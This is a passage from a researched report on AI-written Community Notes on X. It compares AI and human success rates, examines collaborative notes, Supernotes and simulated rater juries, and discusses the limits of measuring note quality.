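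A good reason to filter heavily is that AI writers could overwhelm the people who rate notes, as Li and colleagues warned in 2025. Ratings are already scarce. Of the notes from June that stayed undecided, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. If the Community Writer had submitted a note on every XXL post it had drafted one for, raters would have faced more than eight times as many posts with notes from that feed.

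The thresholds also adapt to demand. In the Small feed, 28.4% of the posts with a draft later had a note submitted, more than twice the share in the XXL feed, but 10.5% of submissions led to a Helpful note in both. DiResta puts the month's output at about 240,000 drafts and 3,600 Helpful notes, counting all feeds and second attempts.

The filters apply only to the Community Writer's own notes. Volunteers can still write about any post it skips, and other AI writers choose their own posts. This is an important safeguard, but it works only as long as enough of them keep writing.

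### Training a model on raters' judgments

Li and colleagues also proposed using ratings to train the writing models themselves. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, in which a small group of people often compare pairs of answers and a model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The version for notes would work in four steps:

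1. The writing model drafts a note for a post.
2. A second model predicts how several different types of raters would rate the draft.
3. From these simulated ratings, the bridging algorithm's formula produces an expected helpfulness score.
4. Training adjusts the writing model so that it becomes more likely to produce drafts with high expected scores.

The prediction has to cover different types of raters because an average across all raters would favor notes that the majority likes. A model trained on the expected helpfulness score would instead have to learn what opposing camps both accept.

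Li and colleagues warn that a simple version of this method would produce notes that all share the same bland style. To prevent this, they suggest also rewarding drafts that try a new style or approach, and having the AI learn from notes written by people. The proposed reward has no separate measure of accuracy, so it does not discourage notes that are persuasive but wrong.

CN Grok seems to apply the same general idea. According to Miller and colleagues, its training uses information about "what people previously found helpful" to improve its research, judgment and presentation. This description is too general to establish that X uses the proposed method. X may predict how different raters would respond and reward the model based on the expected score, or it may have used something simpler, such as training the model to imitate past Helpful notes.

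X publishes the prompts for both writing models and the training code for the models that pick posts and delete notes, so outsiders can study much of the system. But they may not be able to build their own CN Grok, because X prohibits developers from using its interfaces or content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

With this kind of training, past ratings influence which posts the Community Writer chooses, how it writes and which drafts it discards, so raters do more than judge finished notes. But their repeated mistakes can also affect each of these steps. If they have tended to reject accurate notes on a subject, the models may learn to avoid that subject, and future raters will get fewer chances to decide differently.

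### Collaborative notes

On February 5, 2026, X began testing collaborative notes, which AI drafts and contributors can help revise. When a contributor requests a note, Grok writes one, and other contributors then rate it or suggest changes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that the feature was also a way to improve models through "continuous learning from community feedback".

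At first, only contributors with a strong record of Helpful notes could request a draft, and only for posts in English. Contributors needed less of a record to suggest changes, according to *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). When a note changes, X tells the people who made suggestions whether it adopted them and why.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined every collaborative note up to May 5, 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Before contributors see a draft, automated checks reject it if it looks like spam, has an unusual style or gets a low accuracy estimate from a model. The system can try up to ten times to produce an acceptable draft.

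Contributors then submit ratings and suggestions, and the AI decides whether to write a new version. It replaces a note with Not Helpful status fairly readily, but it needs a much stronger reason to change one with Helpful status. It also avoids revisions that would make little difference. A note's status locks after two weeks without changes. People start the process, advise on the text and decide whether the note appears, while the AI writes and revises it.

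About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim in the note, 16% asked for more context, 21% dealt with the program's rules or whether the post needed a note at all, and 5% objected to the use of AI. Nearly half contained nothing checkable. De and colleagues used a model to judge which suggestions had influenced the next version. By this measure, 37.7% of suggestions about sources had an influence, the highest rate of any type, compared with 1.2% of those that only expressed a moral or personal opinion.

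The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. But part of this improvement may be an artifact of the scoring. The system is more likely to replace a version with a very low score, and a score that is low partly by chance tends to be higher next time. A new version also starts with few ratings, which pulls its score toward zero. If the previous score was negative, this looks like an improvement even if the text is no better.

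Better evidence comes from an analysis that covered 285 revisions and accounted for the previous version's score. Scores rose by about 0.085 points more when the AI had adopted a suggestion that challenged a claim, which is roughly a fifth of the 0.40 a note needs to be eligible for Helpful status. Scores rose less when the revision drew on suggestions from people at the political extremes. The analysis can't prove that the suggestions caused these differences, but it supports the idea that people can improve an AI's draft by pointing out factual problems.

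Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones over the same period. The collaborative figure counts every version as a separate note, but counting by post would not close the gap. There were about 1.8 versions per post, so even if every Helpful version was on a different post, at most about 3% of posts had one.

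A shortage of raters probably explains much of it. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, about half the number a note effectively needs to reach Helpful status. The median was 12 for other AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. De and colleagues suspect that some people don't want to help an AI write notes, and that others would like only to rate but feel they have to write a suggestion.

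Most participants were experienced contributors, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves. They also had more polarized rating histories than other raters, which makes agreement harder to reach.

The choice of posts may matter too. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. These posts may have been harder to correct, or too few people may have seen them. De and colleagues therefore see the feature as a way to cover posts that would otherwise have no proposed note, although very few of those posts have received a Helpful note so far.

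Revising a note makes the shortage of ratings worse. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and by the fifth version the figure was 21.7%. De and colleagues suggest notifying earlier raters when a note changes and carrying some information from their ratings over to the new version. Copying the old ratings would credit people with approving text they had never read, so De and colleagues would instead use the raters who judged both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion had changed. A model would make that estimate, so a note could be published partly on the basis of predicted approval.

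## Do AI-written notes do better than human-written ones?

Raters like AI-written notes at least as much as human-written ones and reject them less often. It is less clear whether AI notes are also more likely to appear under posts, because published success rates range from about 9% to 18% for both AI and human writers. Nearly all of this evidence measures raters' approval, which doesn't establish that a note is true.

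### Comparing notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker made the most careful comparison. They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 through January 2026. A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system did not use existing notes. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people proposed 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. Li and Bakker analyzed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 raters.

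Of the AI writer's notes, 13.07% reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. But the AI writer often started later, because X offered AI writers a post only after enough users had questioned it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of notes, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, and the bridging algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

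To get around this problem, Li and Bakker first looked at individual ratings instead of statuses. In each political group, the average AI note received a larger share of "helpful" ratings:

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

They also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between notes and for each rater's leniency. On the scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), its estimates imply that

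AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × rater factor − 0.190 × (rater factor)²

For a rater in the middle of the political line, an AI note therefore scores about 0.10 higher than a human one. The advantage is the same for a left-leaning rater with a factor of −0.5, but it is only about 0.01 for a right-leaning rater at +0.5, and it turns negative a little further to the right. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better across the political spectrum. The group averages in the table support this, but the model gives little reason to expect an advantage among strongly conservative raters, whose approval a note often needs under a bridging algorithm.

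In a second analysis, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. After rescoring, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference is statistically significant but small next to the 0.40 that a note needs for Helpful status. With so few ratings per note, hardly any reached that status, and AI and human notes did not differ significantly in how many did.

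Other checks also found little difference in the chance of publication. When an AI note and a human note on the same post appeared within an hour of each other, 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes reached Helpful status. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the figures were 27.9% and 27.0%. But raters rejected only 0.6% of the AI notes in that group, compared with 4.6% of the human notes.

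Ratings were also close when AI and human notes on the same post were compared directly. When someone rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining cases. Li and Bakker also paired each AI note with each human note on its post and compared their helpfulness scores. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, but this fell to 46.4% when every post counted equally. Posts with many human notes supply many pairs, and some of those notes are presumably weak. A reader needs only one good note, so it would be more useful to compare AI notes with the best human note on each post, which neither percentage measures.

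These results come from one AI writer, whose models are well behind current ones. X labels AI notes on the rating form, so raters could see which notes were AI-written, and nobody knows whether the label raised or lowered the notes' ratings.

### Comparing all notes on the platform

The R Street Institute analyzed all 423,915 notes that people and AI writers proposed on X between September 2025 and March 2026. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. Of the AI notes, 18.0% reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Raters rejected 2.3% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones. AI notes did better in every main topic, including politics, where 15.8% reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human notes.

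X's own figures for June 2026 also favor AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes, and that its Helpful notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes. These shares imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to reach Helpful status as notes by other writers.

The Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings, so other writers' notes received nearly four times as many ratings for each Helpful note. R Street Institute reports a similar gap for the earlier period, when people's notes received 908 ratings per Helpful note and AI writers' notes received 304.

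This looks like a large gain in efficiency, but better notes are only one possible explanation. R Street Institute's threefold gap arises because AI notes succeeded about twice as often and received fewer ratings each, an average of 55 compared with 81 for human notes. A note can have few ratings because it arrived late or because few people saw the post. The Community Writer's early deletions also reduce the number of ratings, but that doesn't mean raters were easier to persuade.

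Miller and colleagues also compared writers' rates of Helpful notes, counting only notes that had a decision, had at least ten ratings or had been withdrawn by their authors. The Community Writer had the highest rate, though its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

### Why the success rates conflict

| Source | Which notes it counts | AI notes with Helpful status | Human notes with Helpful status |
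|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer's notes, and human notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes except collaborative ones, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| DiResta | Notes by X's six accounts, including deleted ones | About 9% | Not given |

The human rate in Li and Bakker's study is twice the rate in R Street Institute's, mainly because the two studies cover notes on different posts. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that users had questioned and that their AI writer classified as worth correcting. R Street Institute counted every human note, including those on posts that hardly anyone saw.

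It also included human notes arguing that a post was not misleading. X never shows these notes to the public, and AI writers cannot submit them. They made up 17.6% of human notes. Leaving them out would raise the human rate to at most 10.9%, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

The choice of posts could explain the rest of AI writers' lead. On posts that an AI writer had chosen, human-written notes reached Helpful status 18.02% of the time, almost the same as the 18.0% that R Street Institute found for AI writers in general. The match is this close by coincidence, but the similar rates suggest that AI writers may owe most of their lead to choosing posts on which raters are likely to agree. Choosing well is useful because it saves raters' time, but it doesn't show that AI writes a better note once the post is chosen.

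Some of the notes counted as human involve AI. R Street Institute identified AI writers by an enrollment code, a method that misses bots that don't use X's official interface. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one such account, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, which produced more than 50,000 notes in a year, all warning about deceptive websites. Some volunteers also use chatbots. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok.

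The AI rates differ for other reasons. Li and Bakker's AI writer usually submitted its notes late, so they got fewer ratings. The 9% figure comes from an October 2026 article by DiResta and two colleagues, who included notes that X's accounts had deleted in the total. For example, if a writer submits 100 notes, deletes 40 that start badly, and ends up with 9 Helpful ones, its success rate is 9% with the deleted notes included and 15% without them.

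Growth has probably lowered the AI rate as well. AI writers submitted 8,109 notes in February 2026, their busiest month in R Street Institute's data, and by June the Community Writer alone was submitting 41% of all notes. To write that many, it had to work through feeds in which fewer posts were misleading. Miller and colleagues report that in June, 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts it submitted notes for ended up with a Helpful note, depending on the feed, which is close to DiResta's 9%.

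A good AI writer does better than most volunteers but worse than the best ones. Li and Bakker's AI writer had a higher hit rate than 79% of human writers with at least 30 notes. DiResta found that X's AI accounts do about as well as other leading AI writers but worse than some of the most prolific human writers.

### Does the "verdict success rate" measure quality?

R Street Institute argues that the share of Helpful notes understates quality, because it treats a note that nobody had time to rate as a failure. It proposes a different measure, the verdict success rate, which leaves out undecided notes:

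verdict success rate = Helpful notes / (Helpful notes + Not Helpful notes)

Of the AI-written notes that received a decision, 88.8% (5,673 of 6,391) were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5% (35,118 of 51,248) of human-written notes. But only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a decision, so these rates exclude most of what both groups wrote.

This measure would give Li and Bakker's AI writer 92% and human writers 81%, even though the AI notes reached Helpful status less often. A writer can score well with notes that raters seldom reject, even if raters also seldom approve them.

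For its forecast, R Street Institute identified 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings and that X's filter for polarized ratings had not stopped, and assumed that about 88% of them would reach Helpful status if people rated them. Among Li and Bakker's AI notes with at least 50 ratings, only 29.4% had reached that status, raters had rejected 0.9%, and about 70% were still undecided. More ratings would probably get some of the 7,040 notes published, but far fewer than 88%. When a note has few ratings, it is hard to tell whether it divides people, and some raters may have read it and moved on because they didn't find it helpful.

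Deleting notes can also inflate the verdict success rate. A writer with 15 Helpful and 15 Not Helpful notes has a rate of 50%. If it had deleted ten of the failures before raters rejected them, the rate would be 75%, with no improvement in the writing. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer's deletions lower its count of Not Helpful notes, so they count deleted notes as low quality in their comparison. R Street Institute's description of its method doesn't mention deletions.

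If only about 8% of the AI notes that R Street Institute left out as undecided (about 1,900 notes) counted as rejected, the AI rate would fall to the human rate of 68.5%. The human rate would also fall if some undecided human notes counted as rejected, so the AI advantage may be real, but this measure can't establish it.

The hit rate is a safer measure because it divides by all notes. Calculated from R Street Institute's counts, it was 15.7% for AI writers and 4.8% for people. AI writers still do better, but the hit rate has the same problem with the choice of posts.

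### Where AI helps least

AI writers are worst at judging whether a post needs a correction. When raters in R Street Institute's data rejected an AI note, they gave "note not needed" as a reason 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly gave the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another was about a public figure's presence at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. R Street Institute estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary, assuming a minute and a half per rating.

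Li and Bakker also found that raters complained about unnecessary notes more often for their AI writer than for human writers. This happened even though the AI read replies to see whether people were taking a post as a joke, and wrote no note for 29% of the posts it retrieved because they did not seem misleading.

AI also has little advantage on posts with AI-generated content. Among raters in the middle of the political spectrum, Li and Bakker's AI writer had an advantage of 0.17 points on health and medicine and 0.15 on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, but only 0.03 on AI-generated content, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI writer had no reverse image search or tool for detecting AI-generated images.

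R Street Institute is more favorable, suggesting that AI is naturally good at detecting altered media. It cites the share of notes in which writers selected "manipulated media" as a problem, which was 39.4% for AI and 13.3% for people. But writers choose this label themselves, so the figures don't measure how often their claims of manipulation were right.

Li and Bakker's AI writer skipped 6.9% of the posts it retrieved because it could not find enough evidence. People wrote notes on 45% of those posts, and 12% of the skipped posts received a Helpful note from a human writer. People wrote notes on 94% of the skipped sports posts and 73% of the skipped posts with AI-generated content. In many cases, evidence seems to have existed that the software couldn't find or use.

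People and AI also use different evidence. In Li and Bakker's data, 18.7% of human notes cited a post on X, compared with 4.2% of AI notes. The AI writer cited Reuters nearly five times as often as people did. Reuters is usually a good source, but a writer can't cite it for a story it hasn't reported yet.

### Nobody has audited the accuracy of AI notes

No independent study appears to have checked a random sample of AI notes against expert judgment, as Allen and colleagues did for vaccine notes before AI writers existed. The closest substitute is how often raters who criticize a note select "incorrect" as a reason. In Li and Bakker's data, they did so in 24.0% of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that raters don't see AI notes as less accurate, but raters can miss mistakes.

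Columbia Journalism Review found many AI notes that were wrong or lacked crucial context, but did not estimate how common they were. In October 2025, a prolific AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of large protests in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but a screenshot of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself. Even a wrong note that is never shown to the public can do harm, because thousands of contributors can see and copy proposed notes.

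The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) considered community-based checking promising but criticized its uneven quality, risk of bias and slow publication. Their criticisms are about notes in general, and are informed opinions rather than measured error rates.

An audit would not have to be very large. If 3% of Helpful AI notes were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 of them would estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. Reviewers would also need to judge human notes on the same posts, without knowing which notes were written by AI.

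### Does AI add to human writing or replace it?

In November 2025, Mantzarlis wrote in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that AI writers "aren't replacing humans – yet". By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of visible notes, and Indicator argued that they were replacing people. A large share doesn't prove replacement, since AI could reach it by adding notes that nobody else would have written.

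The R Street Institute believes that AI mostly adds to the notes people write. AI writers went from under 100 notes a month to more than 8,000 within five months, while people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000. But AI writers still produced less than 13% of notes when the study ended in March, and their greatest growth came afterward.

For June 2026, Miller and colleagues looked at posts with a Helpful note. Only AI writers had proposed notes on 42% of them, only people had on 30%, and both had on 28%. They take the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some volunteers probably did, but others may never have seen the post, or would have written a note if the AI had not been first. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes that stayed up, the Community Writer was first on 60% of posts.

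Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 20, 2026. DiResta found that X's AI accounts wrote 55% of Helpful notes in September 2026. So for every 100 Helpful notes a day before AI, there were 186 a year later, of which people wrote at most 84, and fewer once other AI writers are subtracted.

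By this estimate, people's output of Helpful notes fell by at least 16% in a year, while AI writers added more notes than people used to produce. The estimate is rough because the two sources cover slightly different days in September, but it still suggests that human output has fallen and that AI has added far more notes than were lost.

AI writers may not have caused the fall. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month was already declining in 2025, and Zhou and Hou's research suggests that Grok's answers to questions on X also reduced participation. Indicator also found that the average number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025, while the program shrank worldwide. X still offered AI writers only English posts at the end of that year, so the difference fits the idea that AI discourages people from writing notes. But AI writers were active for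 only the last four months of 2025, too short a time to explain much of the difference.

If people do write less, AI can't yet cover everything they would have written. In June, 41% of the posts with a Helpful note had none from an AI writer. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do best on subjects that change quickly or require "nuanced awareness".

### What better drafting cannot fix

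Elections combine several of these difficulties. In an account of building an AI writer for the 2026 midterms, DiResta separates two kinds of election claims. Some are about rules, such as when polling places close, and an official website can settle them. Others are rumors about something that has just happened, such as a ballot worker being filmed doing something that looks suspicious. These rumors follow familiar patterns, so a model can recognize one quickly. But it can't tell from the pattern what happened in a particular case, and these rumors are occasionally true.

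Someone who knows the circumstances has to investigate and publish an explanation. On Election Day, the officials who could do so are busy running the election. Even after they publish an explanation, DiResta's bot may have to wait for a journalist to repeat it, because many official sites block the bot. A more capable model would write a better note from the same evidence, but it would have to wait just as long.

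According to DiResta's reconstruction, the false claim that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes in Los Angeles began with a screenshot that someone took between two updates to the Associated Press's automated feed. The first update added votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass. The second, about a minute later, added votes for another group, including Pratt. Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes and Bass 12,850.

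AI made the confusion worse at first. X's collaborative notes tool confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had displayed, then drafted a note that presented the zero-vote batch as genuine, citing NBC News and Wikipedia. Grok also called the result anomalous, with the caveat that the data might be incomplete. Both tools gave accurate answers once corrections were online. The early note never reached Helpful status, so in this case the raters' failure to agree also kept a false note from the public.

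DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, and eight argued that it was true. AI writers had produced 13 of the notes. None of the 60 reached Helpful status, not even those with the right evidence. A dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from notes that raters disagree on put nearly all of them in the second group.

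Raters often praise AI notes for clear wording and good sources, but these evidently weren't enough here. One possible reason is that, in Li and Bakker's estimates, the AI advantage disappears among strongly right-leaning raters, and a note defending the count probably needed some of their votes.

The rumor was also part of a larger set of fraud claims. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reports that other posts treated changing odds on prediction markets as evidence of a plot, and that the markets had sponsored some of the influencers' posts. A reader who accepted the correction about the 24,000 votes could still have believed one of the other claims.

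One failed case can't show how often AI notes on elections succeed, and R Street Institute's figures suggest that AI notes do better than human notes on politics overall. But an AI writer can raise its average by avoiding rumors like this one, and X's quota rewards that.

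## What happens when AI summarizes, ranks or matches notes?

An AI writer starts from a post and searches for evidence, but AI can also work with notes that people have already written, most of which never get a decision. It can merge several notes into one, predict which ones raters will approve, or copy an approved note to other posts that make the same claim. This saves human effort, but it also lets a model make some choices that writers and raters would otherwise make.

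### How Supernotes merges several notes

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, suggest two reasons why useful notes fail. Some present only one side, which puts off raters on the other. In other cases, several notes on a post each contain only part of the context. Their example is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if reelected. One note argued that presidents have no authority to cancel debt. Another reported that the administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports, and a third, more combative note said Biden was "not going to do it". All three remained at Needs More Ratings. The merged note, or Supernote, kept the points about authority and credit reports and dropped the combative tone.

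The system produces such a note in five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes 100 candidate summaries. It gets a different selection of the existing notes each time, along with their ratings and the reasons raters gave.
2. A second model predicts how a random sample of X's raters, the "simulated jury", would rate each candidate.
3. The bridging algorithm's formula turns these predictions into an expected helpfulness score.
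4. Filters remove candidates that are biased or speculative, that exceed 280 characters without their links, or that contain a broken link or one that no existing note cited.
5. The system picks the remaining candidate with the highest expected score.

It does no research of its own. De and colleagues accept that this makes it slower than a fully automated fact-checker but expect it to introduce fewer errors.

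The test of Supernotes involved 42 American adults, split equally between left and right. For each of 100 posts, it compared the Supernote with the existing note that had the highest helpfulness score, using the notes and ratings available one hour after the third note. Each participant judged 12 posts without knowing which note was the Supernote.

| Measure | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
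| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Chosen as the more helpful of the two | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.32 | 0.24 |

In a follow-up with 20 other people and 40 of the posts, participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate summary 61.5% of the time. Using the simulated jury therefore seems to produce better notes than summarizing alone.

The results are encouraging, but the test favored the system. De and colleagues included a post only if the system predicted that its Supernote would beat the best existing note and score above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful status. The 75.2% therefore applies only to posts where the system predicted success. Even on these posts, the Supernotes' average score from real people was only 0.32. This is a rough estimate, because only about five people rated each note and none were recruited from X's contributors, but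 it gives no reason to think that most Supernotes would have been shown.

Many posts also have too few notes to merge. By October 2024, contributors had written 1.28 million notes on 738,000 posts, or about 1.7 per post, so at most about 37% of the posts could have had three or more. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) proposes extracting corrections from users' replies instead. Replies appear sooner than notes but are not vetted.

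### What a summary can lose or invent

The filters rejected 8% of candidates for invalid links. Most of these links were real addresses that the model had cut short, and a few were entirely made up. The rejection rate was 22% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Filters can catch such links easily, but these ones don't check whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. De and colleagues list that check as a future improvement.

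A summary can repeat a weak argument from one of its sources. The Supernote about medical debt cites a Supreme Court ruling on student loans as evidence that Biden could not cancel medical debt on his own. That ruling concerned a particular student loan law, so it doesn't settle the question. The argument came from one of the original notes, and the summary only made it sound more measured, which could make raters less likely to question it.

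Merging notes can also create an error that none of the originals contained. Suppose one note says a factory closed in March and another says a new tax took effect in March. A summary might say the factory closed because of the tax. Both links would work and come from existing notes, so the sentence would pass the link filter.

Dissent is especially easy to lose in a summary because the system uses only notes that argue a post is misleading. If three people write corrections and four others explain that the post is accurate or a joke, the summary draws only on the three corrections. Raters could still reject the summary as unnecessary, but they wouldn't learn from its text that anyone had disagreed.

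The experiment can't show how often any of this happens. Participants rated the Supernotes higher on sources, clarity, coverage, context and tone, but nobody checked whether the summaries were accurate.

People still supply all the facts in a Supernote, while the model chooses which facts to keep and which of 100 versions to put forward. It is less clear who would decide whether the public sees it. De and colleagues expect a working system to compare each Supernote with the notes people have proposed and to publish it if it does better. Unless people rate the Supernote first, the simulated jury would make that decision. But De and colleagues also describe the system as a way to enhance human contributions rather than replace them, and want the writers of the merged notes to share the credit. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* likewise supports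 merging notes but opposes fully replacing the people who write them.

### From predicted ratings to a bridging score

To build the simulated jury, De and colleagues trained a neural network on 2.1 million real ratings. The network represents the post's text and the note's text with 512 numbers each, and the rater with two numbers, the rater factor and the rater's leniency. It estimates the probability that each rater would rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

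The system then draws a rating at random according to those probabilities. If it always chose the most likely rating instead, every juror with a 60% chance of finding a note helpful would be counted as rating it helpful, which would inflate the score. When De and colleagues compared predicted scores with the notes' actual scores, random draws reduced the average error from 0.16 to 0.09.

Finally, the system keeps the raters' positions fixed and calculates the note factor and note intercept that best fit the predicted ratings. The intercept is the expected helpfulness score.

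This scoring method can favor a different note than a plain average would. Suppose a jury has 80 raters with a factor of −1 and 20 with a factor of +1, all of average leniency, and the global mean is 0.2. With only two positions, a note's expected score is the midpoint between the two groups' average ratings, minus 0.2.

| Draft | Predicted rating from the 80 | Predicted rating from the 20 | Plain average | Expected helpfulness score |
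|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Draft A has the higher average, but B has the higher bridging score because both camps like it. If the model overestimates how much the smaller camp likes A, predicting 0.60 instead of 0.40, A's expected score rises to 0.55 and the system wrongly picks A, even though only a fifth of the predictions on A were wrong. Mistakes about a small group matter as much here as mistakes about a large one, although the model usually has less data on the small group.

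Choosing the best of many candidates makes such mistakes more likely to affect the result, because the winner is often a draft whose score the model has overestimated. If 100 drafts were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors averaging 0.09 in size, the top score would be about 0.28 too high. Candidates for the same post resemble each other and share much of their error, so the real effect is smaller. It may still help explain why Supernotes with expected scores above 0.40 averaged 0.32 when real people rated them.

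### How closely simulated raters match real ones

De and colleagues' model reached an AUC of 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on ratings from a later period than its training data. The full jury identified the note with the highest actual score on 70% of posts, about twice the rate of random guessing. It was right 76% of the time when choosing between two notes, but only 49% of the time when there were more than three. The jury is accurate enough to help sort notes, but it would often pick the wrong one.

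Other tests skip the individual raters and predict the outcome directly. In *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), most models scored above 0.88 on F1 when predicting whether a note was helpful, but they did worse at predicting the reasons. A high F1 can be misleading when most of the notes are helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) collected 3,713 health notes on which raters had reached a decision. Because 80% of them were Helpful, a program that always answered "helpful" would score 0.89 on F1 for the helpful class. *Beyond the Crowd* avoids this problem by testing on equal numbers of Helpful and Not Helpful notes. It also has one model check relevance and correctness before another judges helpfulness, so it doesn't have to use predicted approval as a measure of accuracy.

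A cheaper way to simulate raters is to describe a person to a general-purpose language model and ask how that person would respond. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues tested this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) on 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics and updated their opinions. Six models each predicted every participant's new opinion. When given participants' real starting opinions, five of the six models made predictions with no systematic lean, though the size of their errors for individuals varied a lot. Adding details about demographics and personality did not consistently help. Pohl and colleagues conclude that simulations without realistic starting opinions are unreliable.

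This favors De and colleagues' method, which infers each rater's position from their actual ratings. But those ratings come from earlier disputes, and people may divide differently on a new subject. Testing on later notes covers some new stories, but not necessarily a new kind of dispute.

Simulations can also misrepresent groups. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compared simulated and real survey answers about believing and sharing misinformation. The models gave too much weight to attitudes and too little to social networks. Hinostroza Fuentes et al. (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models but leave racial disparities intact*, found that models gave Black personas more negative simulated emotions than White ones when the prompts were otherwise identical. That study measured emotional reactions rather than ratings of notes, but a jury built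 from such personas could have similar biases.

De and colleagues' jury avoids this problem because it has no demographic labels. But it treats people with the same factor and leniency as identical, so it can't represent the separate divide over trust in institutions that Andreou and Sirivianos found.

Less is known about other languages, since De and colleagues used only English notes. In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, larger models also predicted helpfulness well in multilingual tests. But a model can predict the overall result without knowing how each camp in a particular country will react, and a simulated jury has to get those reactions right.

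### Ordering the queue or making the decision

Predictions are safest when they only determine which notes raters see first, because people can still reject a bad note that the model ranks highly. Platforms already order their queues, though not necessarily with simulated raters. Meta puts recent notes on fast-spreading posts first and may give more prominence to notes that contributors so far agree are helpful. According to Miller and colleagues, X prioritizes notes by "top writers" when it notifies raters. Only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified for that title. Li and colleagues suggest that software could also group nearly identical notes and show raters a small, varied selection.

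When ratings are scarce, however, the order in which raters see notes can determine which ones reach Helpful status. Suppose writers propose 1,000 notes in a day and raters supply 5,000 ratings. A note effectively needs ten ratings to reach Helpful status, so at most 500 notes have a chance. If the queue always starts with the notes that have the highest predictions, the model's ranking in effect rejects the other half. A platform could reduce this problem by reserving some places in the queue for randomly chosen notes. Ratings of those notes would also show which good notes the model tends to rank too low.

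If a platform published notes based only on predicted ratings, nobody would have to read a note before the public saw it. A wrong prediction of how one camp would rate the note could then put a false or one-sided correction under a post. The platform would also stop collecting the ratings that could expose the mistake. The model could become less accurate as people's views changed, and the platform would have little new data to detect it.

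X has kept this decision with people, even though the Community Writer relies heavily on predictions before that point.

### Reusing an approved note

Matching can correct a repeated claim without people having to write and rate a new note each time. Twitter began with images in 2023. If an experienced contributor marked a note as being about an image, software showed the note on every post it identified as containing the same image, according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*. The company warned that the software would miss some matches because it was set to avoid false ones. X later extended the method to video.

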